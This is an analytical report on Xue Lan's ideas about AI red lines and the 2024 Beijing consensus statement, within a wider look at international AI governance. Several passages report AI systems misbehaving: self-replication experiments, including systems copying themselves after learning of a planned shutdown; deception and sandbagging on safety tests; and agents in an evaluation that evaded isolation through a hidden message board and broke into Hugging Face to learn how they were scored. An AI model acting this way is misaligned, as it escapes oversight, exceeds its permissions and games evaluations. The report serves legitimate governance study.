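# Xue Lan on AI red lines as a tool of international governance

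## Xue Lan and the idea of an AI red line

Xue Lan is a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies how governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2024 he and other Chinese and Western experts signed the Beijing statement, which proposed "red lines" for AI. A red line is a limit that an AI system, or the people using it, must never cross, whatever the benefit. The proposal rests on the hope that countries that compete over nearly everything in AI might still agree on a few things nobody should do. Xue's own remarks on red lines are brief and scattered across speeches, essays and interviews, most of them from 2026. The texts he signed with others are more specific, and some views a reader might attribute to him are inferences from his remarks and those joint texts.

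### His posts and his view of the risks

Xue holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University, according to Kuo in *Agile Governance*, a 2026 episode of the Sinica podcast. From 2000 to 2018 he helped lead Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, part of that time as dean. He is now dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme, and of its Institute for AI International Governance. *专访薛澜* (2026), an interview in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, still gave him both titles on 20 November 2026. He also chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and sits on a United Nations committee of experts on public administration, according to the biographical note to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), his speech on how societies absorb the technology. Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for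 Chinese government ‘red lines’*, in the South China Morning Post, describes him as a Chinese government adviser.

None of these posts lets him commit the Chinese state to anything, but they give him a hearing among people who can. They also give him reasons to speak well of official policy, which he does warmly in Chinese state media.

Xue argues for setting limits early partly to protect the development of AI. Explaining why China issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, he said in *薛澜*, a page on the 清华大学苏世民书院 website, that small problems pile up if people ignore them, and that the whole society may eventually turn against a technology and halt its development. He described innovation and governance as two wheels that move AI forward together.

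Xue sorted the dangers of AI into three kinds in a People's Daily interview at the end of July 2026, published in English in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026). The first is malicious use or misuse, where people do harm with AI; the second is loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop the system; and the third is systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on the different parts of society. He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear, while systemic effects were only starting because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

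Xue worries most about loss of control. He described a cycle of self-improvement in which an AI system carries out the whole process of improving itself, without human engineers, and nobody can tell how capable it will become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. He also held that humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems.

Xue had set out this worry more fully two years earlier as a co-author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in the journal Science in May 2024. The paper appears in English and Chinese in 清华大学公共管理学院's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao led the group, which described how a system with undesirable goals might win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy its algorithms across server networks to escape intervention. The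 group asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper is good evidence of what Xue was willing to endorse, but because it has so many authors, it is weaker evidence of how he would put any single point himself.

### What a red line is

The phrase "whatever the benefit" in the definition separates a red line from most other prohibitions, which allow exceptions when the gain is large enough. A red line rules out an option before anyone weighs the gains.

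The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on the future of AI, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. The European Union's AI Act limits use by restricting how people may use AI-based video surveillance. A rule that an AI agent must never spy on someone through a webcam, even to help fulfil a legitimate request, limits behaviour. A government can usually deter people from prohibited uses with penalties after the fact, but enforcing a limit on what a system does by itself may need design requirements and checks before release, especially where the harm would be severe.

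Xue's three kinds of risk do not all fit this division equally well. Limits on use address misuse and limits on behaviour address loss of control, but systemic effects are harder to place. If AI puts millions of people out of work, it may do so through many lawful decisions by employers, with no single act that a red line could forbid.

The same council members list three properties of a good red line: people can define and measure the forbidden act, nearly everyone finds it plainly unacceptable, and the prohibition holds across places, times and contexts. Several of their own candidates fall short. One is "No advising on weapons of mass destruction", but whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. Xue's remark to People's Daily that value judgements "must never be delegated to artificial intelligence" is phrased as a red line and has the same weakness,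 since it is hard to say where a value judgement begins.

People often run red lines together with three other instruments.

| Instrument | What happens at the limit | Does it weigh benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | The act is a violation in itself | No |
| Risk threshold | Extra precautions begin | Yes, when officials choose the precautions |
| Ordinary rule | Officials permit, restrict or forbid | Yes |
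| Pause | Development stops for a time, including harmless work | Yes, when officials decide to begin or end it |

The concept closest to a red line is a threshold. Xue and his co-authors in the Science paper proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Reaching a milestone triggers stricter duties but is not an offence. The paper also shows why a red line needs thresholds before it. Tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability, but they cannot reliably rule one out, because a system that failed at a task in the laboratory may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Decisions that depend on a system staying behind a red line therefore need "large safety margins", so in practice the developer has to stop or add safeguards before reaching the line. Better tests would allow smaller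 margins.

One of Xue's own examples illustrates an ordinary rule. In his speech on AI and society, he recalled visiting California's utilities regulator, whose representatives thought that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long-haul routes and could prevent accidents caused by tired drivers. They still expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions objected. Safety, jobs and cost all count in such a decision, and another state could reasonably decide it differently. A red line does not allow that kind of bargaining, although its drafters may fix exceptions in advance, each of which makes the line less clear. For instance, the council's candidate line against physical attacks on humans might allow an exception for authorised military use.

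A pause stops work for a time whether or not a given project is dangerous, while a red line has no end date and prohibits only what crosses it. Xue told People's Daily that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to press the "pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he discussed the danger of runaway self-improvement without answering directly, so the exchange does not show that he supports one. A red line can still have the effect of a pause, since a line against self-improvement without human engineers would halt a project until its developers could show that they would not cross it.

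### Two uses of the phrase in China

In China, "red line" can mean a limit the government sets on domestic AI applications or one that countries agree on. Xue has used the term in both senses.

Xue used the idea in a domestic context on 25 March 2026 at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the island of Hainan, where he suggested drawing clear red lines for AI applications. Ji gives the suggestion one sentence in an article about advisers who wanted the government to step in over job losses and data security. The article's main speaker is Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary general of the State Council, China's cabinet. She said that applications which merely replace workers, without improving service or helping the environment, need "careful scrutiny". She was asking for their costs and benefits to be weighed.

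*Smart tech seen under spotlight, but the real star is human* (Li, 2026), a China Daily column, gives a fuller account of Xue's remarks at Boao about AI and work. Xue noted that earlier technologies replaced physical labour, while AI is starting to affect cognitive labour as well. He said people assume from experience that new jobs will appear, but this time that "may not necessarily hold true". He called for stronger policies, especially on social security, to support workers who lose their income while they move between jobs. The column does not mention red lines.

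Any account of what he wanted the domestic lines to forbid is therefore partly a guess. The best clue is what he said on a panel in Beijing two days earlier, summarised in China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026). Xue discussed AI agents, which carry out complex tasks on their own, and the agent tool OpenClaw in particular. He cited an evaluation of 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, in which researchers found security problems in 36.8%. He proposed isolating an agent's permissions, monitoring it throughout, running it in a protected environment and settling which responsibilities fall to the user and which to the platform. He also called for a move from "static control to dynamic boundary management". A boundary that regulators keep adjusting may suit agents well, but it is quite different from a limit that nobody may ever cross.

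He has been more definite, though still brief, about limits between countries. In August 2026 he suggested red lines in the form of technical standards, similar to the international safety norms on nuclear non-proliferation, according to 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), the summary of a television interview by the business broadcaster Yicai. The summary adds that the nuclear comparison is limited because people fully know what a nuclear weapon does, while much about AI remains unknown.

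Two months later, in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, an essay on the state of global AI governance, Xue (2026) took as the basic principle that AI must always remain under human control. He listed shared concerns on which he thought international consensus was firmest: keeping AI out of the design and synthesis of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, protecting critical infrastructure from AI attacks, and preventing loss of control. He used the word *dixian* ("bottom line") rather than *hongxian* ("red line"). The content overlaps with the red lines he had signed in Beijing in 2024, but here Xue presents the items as subjects for technical cooperation, such as mutual recognition of safety tests, and does not draft prohibitions.

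### The pacing problem and agile governance

Any fixed limit on AI has to remain workable as the technology changes. Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, so a careful regulation can be out of date by the time it is ready. Scholars call this the pacing problem, and Xue has pointed to it for years. At a Beijing forum in March 2024 he put it first among five challenges of governing AI, as 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) records, and explained that every law must first pass through rounds of argument and consultation. On Kuo's podcast he added that AI is unusual even among new technologies, because frontier models now change within months or weeks and because they reach into every part of life.

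Xue's answer is agile governance, which has three elements. He explained it to US Senator Bernie Sanders at a public meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. The transcript is in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

- Regulators give up on being accurate and comprehensive all the time. They act quickly, accept some holes in the rules and update them later.
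- Government and companies stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on the risks together. Xue's remarks of 2024 supply the reason: companies do not know what worries the government most, officials do not know what risks the technology may bring, and sometimes the two sides share the same ignorance.
- Regulators avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests".

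Xue cited China's temporary measures on generative AI, which responded to large language models, as an example of rules that follow the technology. He conceded that the Chinese system "still has weaknesses and problems".

Red lines fit poorly with the first and third elements, because agile rules are provisional and gentle, while a red line should stay fixed and crossing it should have serious consequences. A red line would fit most naturally under the exception for clear danger, but Xue did not mention red lines in that answer, and the exception as he worded it concerns how severely to punish an act, not whether the act is ever permissible. The exception also assumes that the danger is clear, though Xue had told Sanders earlier in the same meeting that people may not be able to foresee AI risks.

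The Science paper handles that uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, showing among other things that their systems will not cross certain red lines. Regulators would not need to identify the danger first. They could also stay agile by updating the evidence they require without changing the red line itself. For example, a ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval could keep the same wording for years, even if each new generation of models required new tests. Red lines in the form of technical standards, which Xue suggested in August 2026, would probably become outdated sooner.

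## What the 2024 Beijing statement forbids

The ban on AI systems copying themselves comes from the Beijing statement, published as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts that began near Oxford in October 2023. The statement sets out five prohibitions, each a sentence or two long, and a plan for enforcing them. The signatories compared the task with the Cold War effort to avert nuclear war and expected to add to the list at later meetings.

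### The meeting and the signatories

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, co-hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI on 10 and 11 March 2024. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names Xue as one of the governance experts who worked with computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. It does not credit any particular wording to him.

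The participants agreed on the statement on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The announcement does not name the officials or mention any promise from them, so this is weak evidence of government support.

Twenty-four people signed the statement, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the organisation Concordia AI. They included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and two Chinese industry figures, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. Concordia AI considered the two industry signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed much concern about the most advanced AI, but added that the statement did not bind their companies. None of the Beijing signatories on IDAIS's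 own list has a post at a leading American AI laboratory.

### The five lines

All five lines limit what AI systems may do or be able to do, and none directly limits what people may do with them.

| Line | What no AI system should do | What the ban falls on | Words open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | An ability | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
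| Power-seeking | Act to increase its power and influence too far | An action | "unduly" |
| Assistance with weapons | Make people much more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | An effect on what people can do | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself | An ability | "autonomously", "serious" |
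| Deception | Be able to keep its designers or regulators mistaken about whether it could or would cross the other lines | An ability | "consistently" |

If a red line bans an ability, regulators can test for it in a laboratory and stop a system before it does any harm. But the ban also covers systems that have never misused the ability, including some whose developers want it for good purposes. A ban on an action spares those systems, though regulators may learn of a breach only afterwards.

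The red line on replication requires both human approval and human assistance. Suppose an engineer tells a system to copy itself and does nothing more. She has approved the copying but has not assisted with it. Read literally, the text therefore forbids a system that can finish the job alone. If approval were enough, anyone who wanted a self-copying system could give it permission. The approval must be explicit, so silence does not count, but the text does not specify whether one approval can cover a thousand copies. The ban on self-improvement is clearer in one respect. It extends to creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a developer cannot escape it by calling the improved system a different model.

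What the red line on power-seeking forbids depends on the word "unduly". An AI agent that obtains a password to finish a task has gained a little power, and nobody wants to forbid every such step. The signatories gave no standard for what counts as undue. A regulator could define it by permissions, so that a system may not acquire money, computing power or access that its operator has not granted. The organisers were stricter in their announcement than in the statement, saying that developers should not build systems capable of power-seeking, which would rule out almost any capable agent.

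The word "substantially" in the weapons line needs a baseline, because the value of a chatbot's help depends on what the user already knows. The signatories did not specify whether to compare that help with a search engine, a textbook or an expert. The reference to the two conventions is also ambiguous. It could mean that an AI system must not violate them or that it must not help people violate them. The second reading makes more sense, because treaties bind states, not software. Nuclear weapons are covered only by the ban on helping with design, so helping someone obtain the material for a bomb falls outside the literal text.

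The red line on cyberattacks does not cover attacks that a person directs step by step, however destructive. It also covers only attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Testers cannot cause such losses to find out whether a system could, so they have to infer its ability from exercises in simulated networks.

The deception line protects the other four, because evidence about them comes largely from watching how a system behaves. A system that deliberately did badly on a replication test would look safe, and regulators would approve it. The line therefore covers only misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines. A chatbot that flatters its users or lies to them about other subjects does not cross it.

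This red line is also the hardest to enforce, because a system that successfully hides an ability leaves no sign of it in the tests. If the tests do reveal the ability, developers can argue that the system does not mislead them "consistently". Regulators would need evidence that does not depend on the system's cooperation, such as records of its actions outside the tests.

### Self-replication at Fudan University

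Nine months after the meeting, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) reported that two AI systems could already copy themselves. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built the systems on language models that Meta and Alibaba had released for anyone to download. They told each system to replicate itself and left it to work without human help. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate copy that was running, worked like the original and did not depend on it. The system with Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and the one with Alibaba's in nine of ten, and neither system refused in any trial.

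The researchers approved the copying, and even ordered it, but did not assist. Read literally, the statement therefore supports the claim in the paper's title. The system was arguably far from escaping anyone's control, since it copied itself on request and on equipment the researchers had prepared. That matters for judging the danger, but the signatories banned the ability, and such a ban is useful only if it draws the line well short of an actual escape.

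A larger study by the same group weakens the objection. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems, and 11 of them replicated themselves. The smallest successful models had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size, and could run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10% of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The group also staged situations in which a system learned, while working on an unrelated task, that people intended to shut it down. In some runs the system then copied itself without human instruction or approval.

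OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models in the same period and found that the models could complete only a few of the sub-tasks involved. Pan and colleagues attributed part of the difference in results to the software that lets a model act on a computer. The companies had not described this software in enough detail for others to reproduce their tests.

In later work at Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether models could spread across cheap everyday devices. Stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, though Zhou and Freeman thought these models might catch up within months. A model of 14 billion parameters could therefore pass the Fudan test and fail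 this one. Because "able to copy itself" covers a range of abilities, regulators would have to decide how much help a test may give before the result counts.

If the signatories accept the Fudan test, they must also accept that some systems had already crossed the red line by the end of 2024. Nobody can withdraw those models, because anyone may have downloaded them. The signatories had wanted researchers to turn the red lines into workable tests before there was "a meaningful risk of them being crossed".

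### AI that leads research under supervision

Self-improvement raises a different wording problem because it may happen gradually. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

This does not cross the line on any ordinary reading, since people supervised the work and presumably approved it. The figure also does not show that Claude could have done the remaining work alone, which is what a ban on the ability concerns. But the wording does not specify how much supervision counts as "assistance". An engineer who reads every change is plainly assisting, but one who approves hundreds of changes a day based on another model's summary may contribute almost nothing, even though each approval is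 explicit.

Xue's warning about AI that improves itself without human engineers, in the interview that Pekingnology translated, has the same gap. If the limit is reached only when no engineers are involved, a laboratory where AI does 99% of the work is still within it, although it may be only a few weeks from exceeding it. A usable rule would need a threshold well before that point, for example a duty to show that named people understand and can reverse each important change.

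### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

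Whether the cyberattack line covers this case depends on the amount of harm. The agents attacked a real company that was not part of their evaluation. If the losses were modest, the break-in itself does not meet the statement's threshold, and regulators would have to argue that agents able to do this could also have done serious damage. That argument seems strong, but it is an inference about what might have happened. Because the statement says "no AI system", regulators would also have to treat the hundreds of agents that worked together as one system, since perhaps none could have succeeded alone.

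The power-seeking line may also apply, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them, which most people would call undue. But the statement forbids actions "to unduly increase" power, and the agents seem to have wanted information about their scores. They may not have crossed the line if "to" refers to purpose, but they did if it refers to effect. Effect is the better basis for a rule, since investigators can establish what access an agent gained far more easily than why it wanted that access.

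The deception line forbids AI systems that can consistently mislead their developers about their abilities. The hidden message board shows that the agents could evade the isolation their developers had set up, but METR's findings do not establish that they could consistently mislead OpenAI in this way.

### The plan for enforcement

The signatories wanted governments to immediately begin registering domestic AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would show each government which advanced systems exist within its borders and give it the means to stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would then adopt requirements that match across countries.

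To press governments to comply, the signatories proposed that a country's developers could sell abroad only if an international audit found that the country's regulations met the common standard. A careful company could thus lose its foreign markets if its government's rules fell short. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers but did not specify their design.

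Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The statement also calls for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share that Xue and his co-authors proposed in Science two months later.

The three cases show weaknesses in this plan. A computing-power threshold would probably miss a model small enough to run on a personal computer, so registration would also have to depend on capability, and somebody would have to test small models to see which ones qualify. Controlling market access does little about dangers that arise inside a company. Anthropic's use of Claude in research involves no sale to anyone, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation. Registering training runs is better suited to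 such cases because it applies before a product exists, but it would help only if the government also had the right to see how a company uses its systems internally.

### What Xue said himself

Signatories sometimes departed from the joint text when they spoke for themselves. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the call for a third of research budgets, but at a public panel later that month he suggested 10% or 15%.

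Xue sat on the same panel. Bit Wise (2024), a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, translated the discussion with machine help in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* The moderator asked Xue about the safety of open-source AI and about government policy. He did not mention red lines or the statement he had just signed in either answer. He called for "a global risk prevention and control mechanism" that governments, companies and research institutions would agree on as soon as possible, and admitted that this would be hard to put into practice.

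Xue's view of open source is in tension with the statement. He said that open source should be encouraged, at least at the stage of basic research, and that people who intend to do evil will find a way whether or not a model is open. He argued that a system to stop individuals and organisations from abusing the technology would be a better response. A system aimed at misuse by people would not deal with a freely available model that can copy itself, which the Fudan group reported at the end of the year. The statement's plan would give governments the means to restrict the distribution of such a model.

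Xue came closer to the idea of red lines in an interview with the magazine China Newsweek on 19 March 2024, eight days after the meeting. According to AI Safety in China, he described safety, particularly "bottom lines" on safety, as one of the two core elements of AI governance. He thought countries could agree on global rules for these, much as they have for civil aviation, while each country handled the ordinary risks of AI in society itself. He wanted to keep AI with general, human-like abilities from escaping human control and to stop extremist groups from misusing AI. He also called for a ban on military uses of AI, which goes beyond the Beijing statement.

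Signatories other than Xue spoke of red lines at the China Development Forum on 24 March. According to the summary by 中国发展研究基金会, the foundation that organises the forum, the proposal came from Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua computer scientist who had also signed the statement. Zhang cited it by its Chinese title, which translates as "Beijing International Consensus on AI Safety". Xue listed obstacles to governing AI, including geopolitical rivalry, and proposed joint safety research, agile governance, self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance and cooperation between China and the United States. The summary may leave things out, but citing this forum as evidence that Xue called for red lines would misattribute Zhang's proposal.

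His 2026 remarks are firmer on substance. He warned People's Daily about self-improvement, which matches half of the first Beijing red line, though he did not mention the statement or discuss systems that copy themselves. In the same interview he endorsed a common description of AI as a partner, in which humans are not its masters and it must never become theirs. In Pekingnology's translation, the interviewer points out that a partner is an agent in its own right, and Xue replies that this will probably be a point of contention and falls back on human control.

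Xue may have gone further in joint texts. At the Capitol Hill meeting in April 2026, he spoke of "guardrails", but his fellow panellist Zeng Yi said Xue supported a statement that people should stop superintelligence, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

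## Why rival states might accept red lines

Xue gave his fullest reasons for expecting rivals to cooperate on AI safety at the Capitol Hill meeting where he spoke of "guardrails". He has not presented them as an argument for red lines. This report reconstructs such an argument, with five premises, from his remarks there and elsewhere.

1. Some dangers from AI cross borders, so one country's failure endangers all. Xue states this: "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."
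2. Rivals therefore share an interest in guardrails even while they compete. Xue states this too.
3. The story of a two-country race between the United States and China is inaccurate. Xue states this in almost the same words.
4. Present international efforts are too fragmented to serve the shared interest. Xue calls them fragmented and less effective than they should be.
5. A short list of prohibitions is easier to agree on than a full set of rules. This is an inference.

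Xue does not appear to have stated the fifth premise anywhere. He came closest in March 2024, when he told China Newsweek that countries could agree on global rules for the "bottom lines" of safety and handle ordinary risks themselves. This division matches the premise, but he did not say that prohibitions are easier to negotiate than other rules. Ji reported that Xue also called for clear red lines at the Boao Forum, but that call concerned applications of AI and came up in a domestic debate.

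The gap matters because the first four premises support almost any form of cooperation. They support joint research or an emergency hotline as much as a red line, and Xue usually names measures like the first two when he says what the two countries should do together.

### The exchange with Senator Sanders

Sanders held the meeting on the evening of 29 April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue and Zeng Yi joined online from China, where it was already 30 April. Xue spoke four times, according to the full transcript in Pekingnology.

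Sanders first asked Xue whether the world had come together against the threat of AI as it had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that it was trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He listed the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, a United Nations scientific panel, a UN dialogue planned for July, and regional and bilateral initiatives. He said these efforts fall short because people may not foresee the risks, the technology changes faster than its governance, and geopolitics makes it very hard for the leading countries to design guardrails together.

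Sanders then asked what China itself was doing. Besides agile governance, Xue described an "adaptive" approach that adds rules in layers. China began with general principles, then passed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and then added measures for particular technologies. Chinese companies had also signed voluntary safety commitments, which they updated at the Shanghai AI conference in 2025.

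When asked about children and social media, Xue said that China had long regulated online information to keep it safe for children and society, and he mentioned new rules meant to ensure that information is accurate. He added that governance is always catching up.

Finally, Sanders asked the panel what history teaches about cooperating in an existential crisis, and Xue added a point about geopolitics. He said people should first drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China, because disruptive innovation could change the landscape entirely. He saw a global race to build models that are good, safe and reliable. He proposed "safe zones" where the two countries share interests despite their rivalry, such as safety standards, technology and protocols. He also wanted them to help other countries build AI capacity, because he thought a world where only a few countries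 and companies have the most powerful tools would be "frightening".

In a slightly different version published by I-AIIG, Xue's own institute, Sanders asks Xue directly about geopolitical rivalry, quoting an earlier lecture in which Xue called it "the big elephant in the room". This version also describes the protocols as "for emergencies". The institute's news report, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), adds mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, which appear in neither transcript. Xue does not mention red lines in any of the three versions.

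### The obstacles and remedies of 2024

Xue had given a longer analysis at the China Development Forum on 24 March 2024, listing five obstacles and, separately, five remedies. The summary by 中国发展研究基金会 lists all ten, and Geopolitechs (2024), an English-language newsletter, quotes his explanations at greater length. The table pairs the obstacles with the remedies by subject.

| Obstacle | Xue's explanation | Related remedy |
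|---|---|---|
| Pacing problem | Laws must pass through rounds of argument while the technology moves on | Agile governance |
| Unequal information | Officials and companies each have blind spots | Self-regulation by companies, as in civil aviation and nuclear power |
| Unequal costs | Misusing AI is cheap, but preventing misuse is expensive | Research on safety technology, especially with other countries |
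| Regime complex | Many bodies overlap, and none has authority over the rest | Stronger global governance |
| Geopolitics | China and the United States compete fiercely over technology | Cooperation between the two on AI, and an end to "small yard, high fence" |

A regime complex is a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements with no single authority above them. Xue asked whether the United Nations was the biggest of these bodies, and answered that it may not be able to manage many companies. China's government can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones. These limits explain the fourth premise more fully than the word "fragmented" does.

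Xue also said that preventing misuse of AI costs far more than the harm the misuse might cause. If that were true of every danger, governments would do better to put up with the harm. It may be true of petty fraud, but it can hardly be true of an engineered pandemic. His point favours a short list of red lines, covering only the worst harms, though he did not draw that conclusion.

### If the race is real

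The third premise is the weakest of Xue's stated premises. Governments act on present conditions, even if new leaders may well emerge from other countries in time. In July 2026 Xue himself told People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the largest models, according to Pekingnology's translation. In a speech published the same month, Xue described a "long-term competition" in AI and hoped that China would move from following the technology to shaping its global development.

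Many in Washington also see AI as a race with China. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes Sanders as breaking with this bipartisan view. Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, portrayed AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, and that China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering".

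Xiao Qian, a vice dean of Xue's institute, makes a better argument than Xue does. In *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (2026), she points out that AI depends on global supply chains, research networks and mobile talent, which no single nation controls. That is a good reason to think racing is unwise, but states often act unwisely. If Xue is right that other countries will catch up, red lines become harder to maintain, because a deal between the United States and China would not bind a third country.

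Xue's argument does not need the third premise, because the second already allows for competition. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who sat on the same panel, argued that Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other at all, but that it was enough for each to know a nuclear attack would be suicidal for the other. Whether the same holds for AI depends on what a state gains by crossing a red line while its rival holds back.

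A small example, not taken from Xue, illustrates this. Two states each decide whether to respect a red line, and the table gives the payoff to one of them.

| This state's choice | The other respects the line | The other crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the line | 4 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 3 or 5 | 1 |

Suppose first that crossing alone is worth 3. A state that expects its rival to respect the line does better by respecting it too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If it expects the rival to cross, it does better by crossing too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that the rival respects the line, respecting it is worth 4*p* on average and crossing it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Respecting the line is better once *p* exceeds one half, so moderate trust is enough to make a state respect it.

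Now suppose that a state gets 5 if it alone crosses the red line. Each state then does better by crossing, whatever its rival does, so both cross and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Trust is not enough here, because even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by crossing.

A penalty can fix this. If a state that crosses the line loses 4 whenever others detect it, and *q* is the chance of detection, crossing alone is worth 5 − 4*q*. That is less than 4 only if *q* exceeds one in four. The required chance of detection rises quickly with the value of crossing. If crossing alone were worth 7 before the penalty, *q* would have to exceed three in four, and if it were worth more than 8, even certain detection would not deter a state. A state that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might value crossing that highly.

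The danger of the technology can also reduce the expected payoff from crossing a red line. If a state that crosses alone has a one in five chance of losing control of its own system and ending with 0, its payoff of 5 is worth only 4 on average. Any greater risk makes restraint the better choice even without a penalty. Tegmark similarly argues that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will merely be the first to lose control of it.

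The five Beijing lines probably differ in how much enforcement they need. A government that fears runaway self-improvement has a selfish reason to avoid it. Autonomous cyberattack is more tempting, because an attacker may expect the damage to fall on someone else. But neither of two rival governments gains if criminals acquire tools for such attacks. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research reports that participants at an IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026 warned of this shared threat. They thought groups with limited skills might master some methods of attack now reserved for states within a year.

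### Different meanings of safety

The second premise holds only if the two governments want protection from the same things. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, doubts this. He examined standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity". Developers have to test their models on at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

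Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and praised the government's work instead. The third recommended some but also promoted official initiatives. In his answer to Sanders about children, Xue moved from protecting children to ensuring that information is true, which shows how easily these meanings mix.

Officials who worry about political content may also worry about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme AI risks. Such warnings are also meant for Chinese audiences. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, most of the Chinese experts'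 statements it collects were in Chinese, and many came from events with exclusively Chinese audiences.

The two countries' shared interest is thus narrower than the word "safety" suggests, which is a reason to prefer red lines to general safety cooperation. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without approval means much the same in both countries and doesn't involve what a chatbot says about Taiwan. Differing definitions of safety are a bigger problem for mutual recognition of safety tests, which Xue also favours, because an American regulator that accepted a Chinese certificate would need to know which of the 31 risks it covered.

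### The nuclear comparison

The Beijing signatories compared their task with Cold War cooperation, and in August 2026 Xue drew a cautious parallel with nuclear non-proliferation. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Overcoming the trap of the nuclear technology analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that such parallels mislead. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities that outsiders can watch, whereas AI spreads through open research and freely available code. Su and Jia think AI is more like solar power in this respect.

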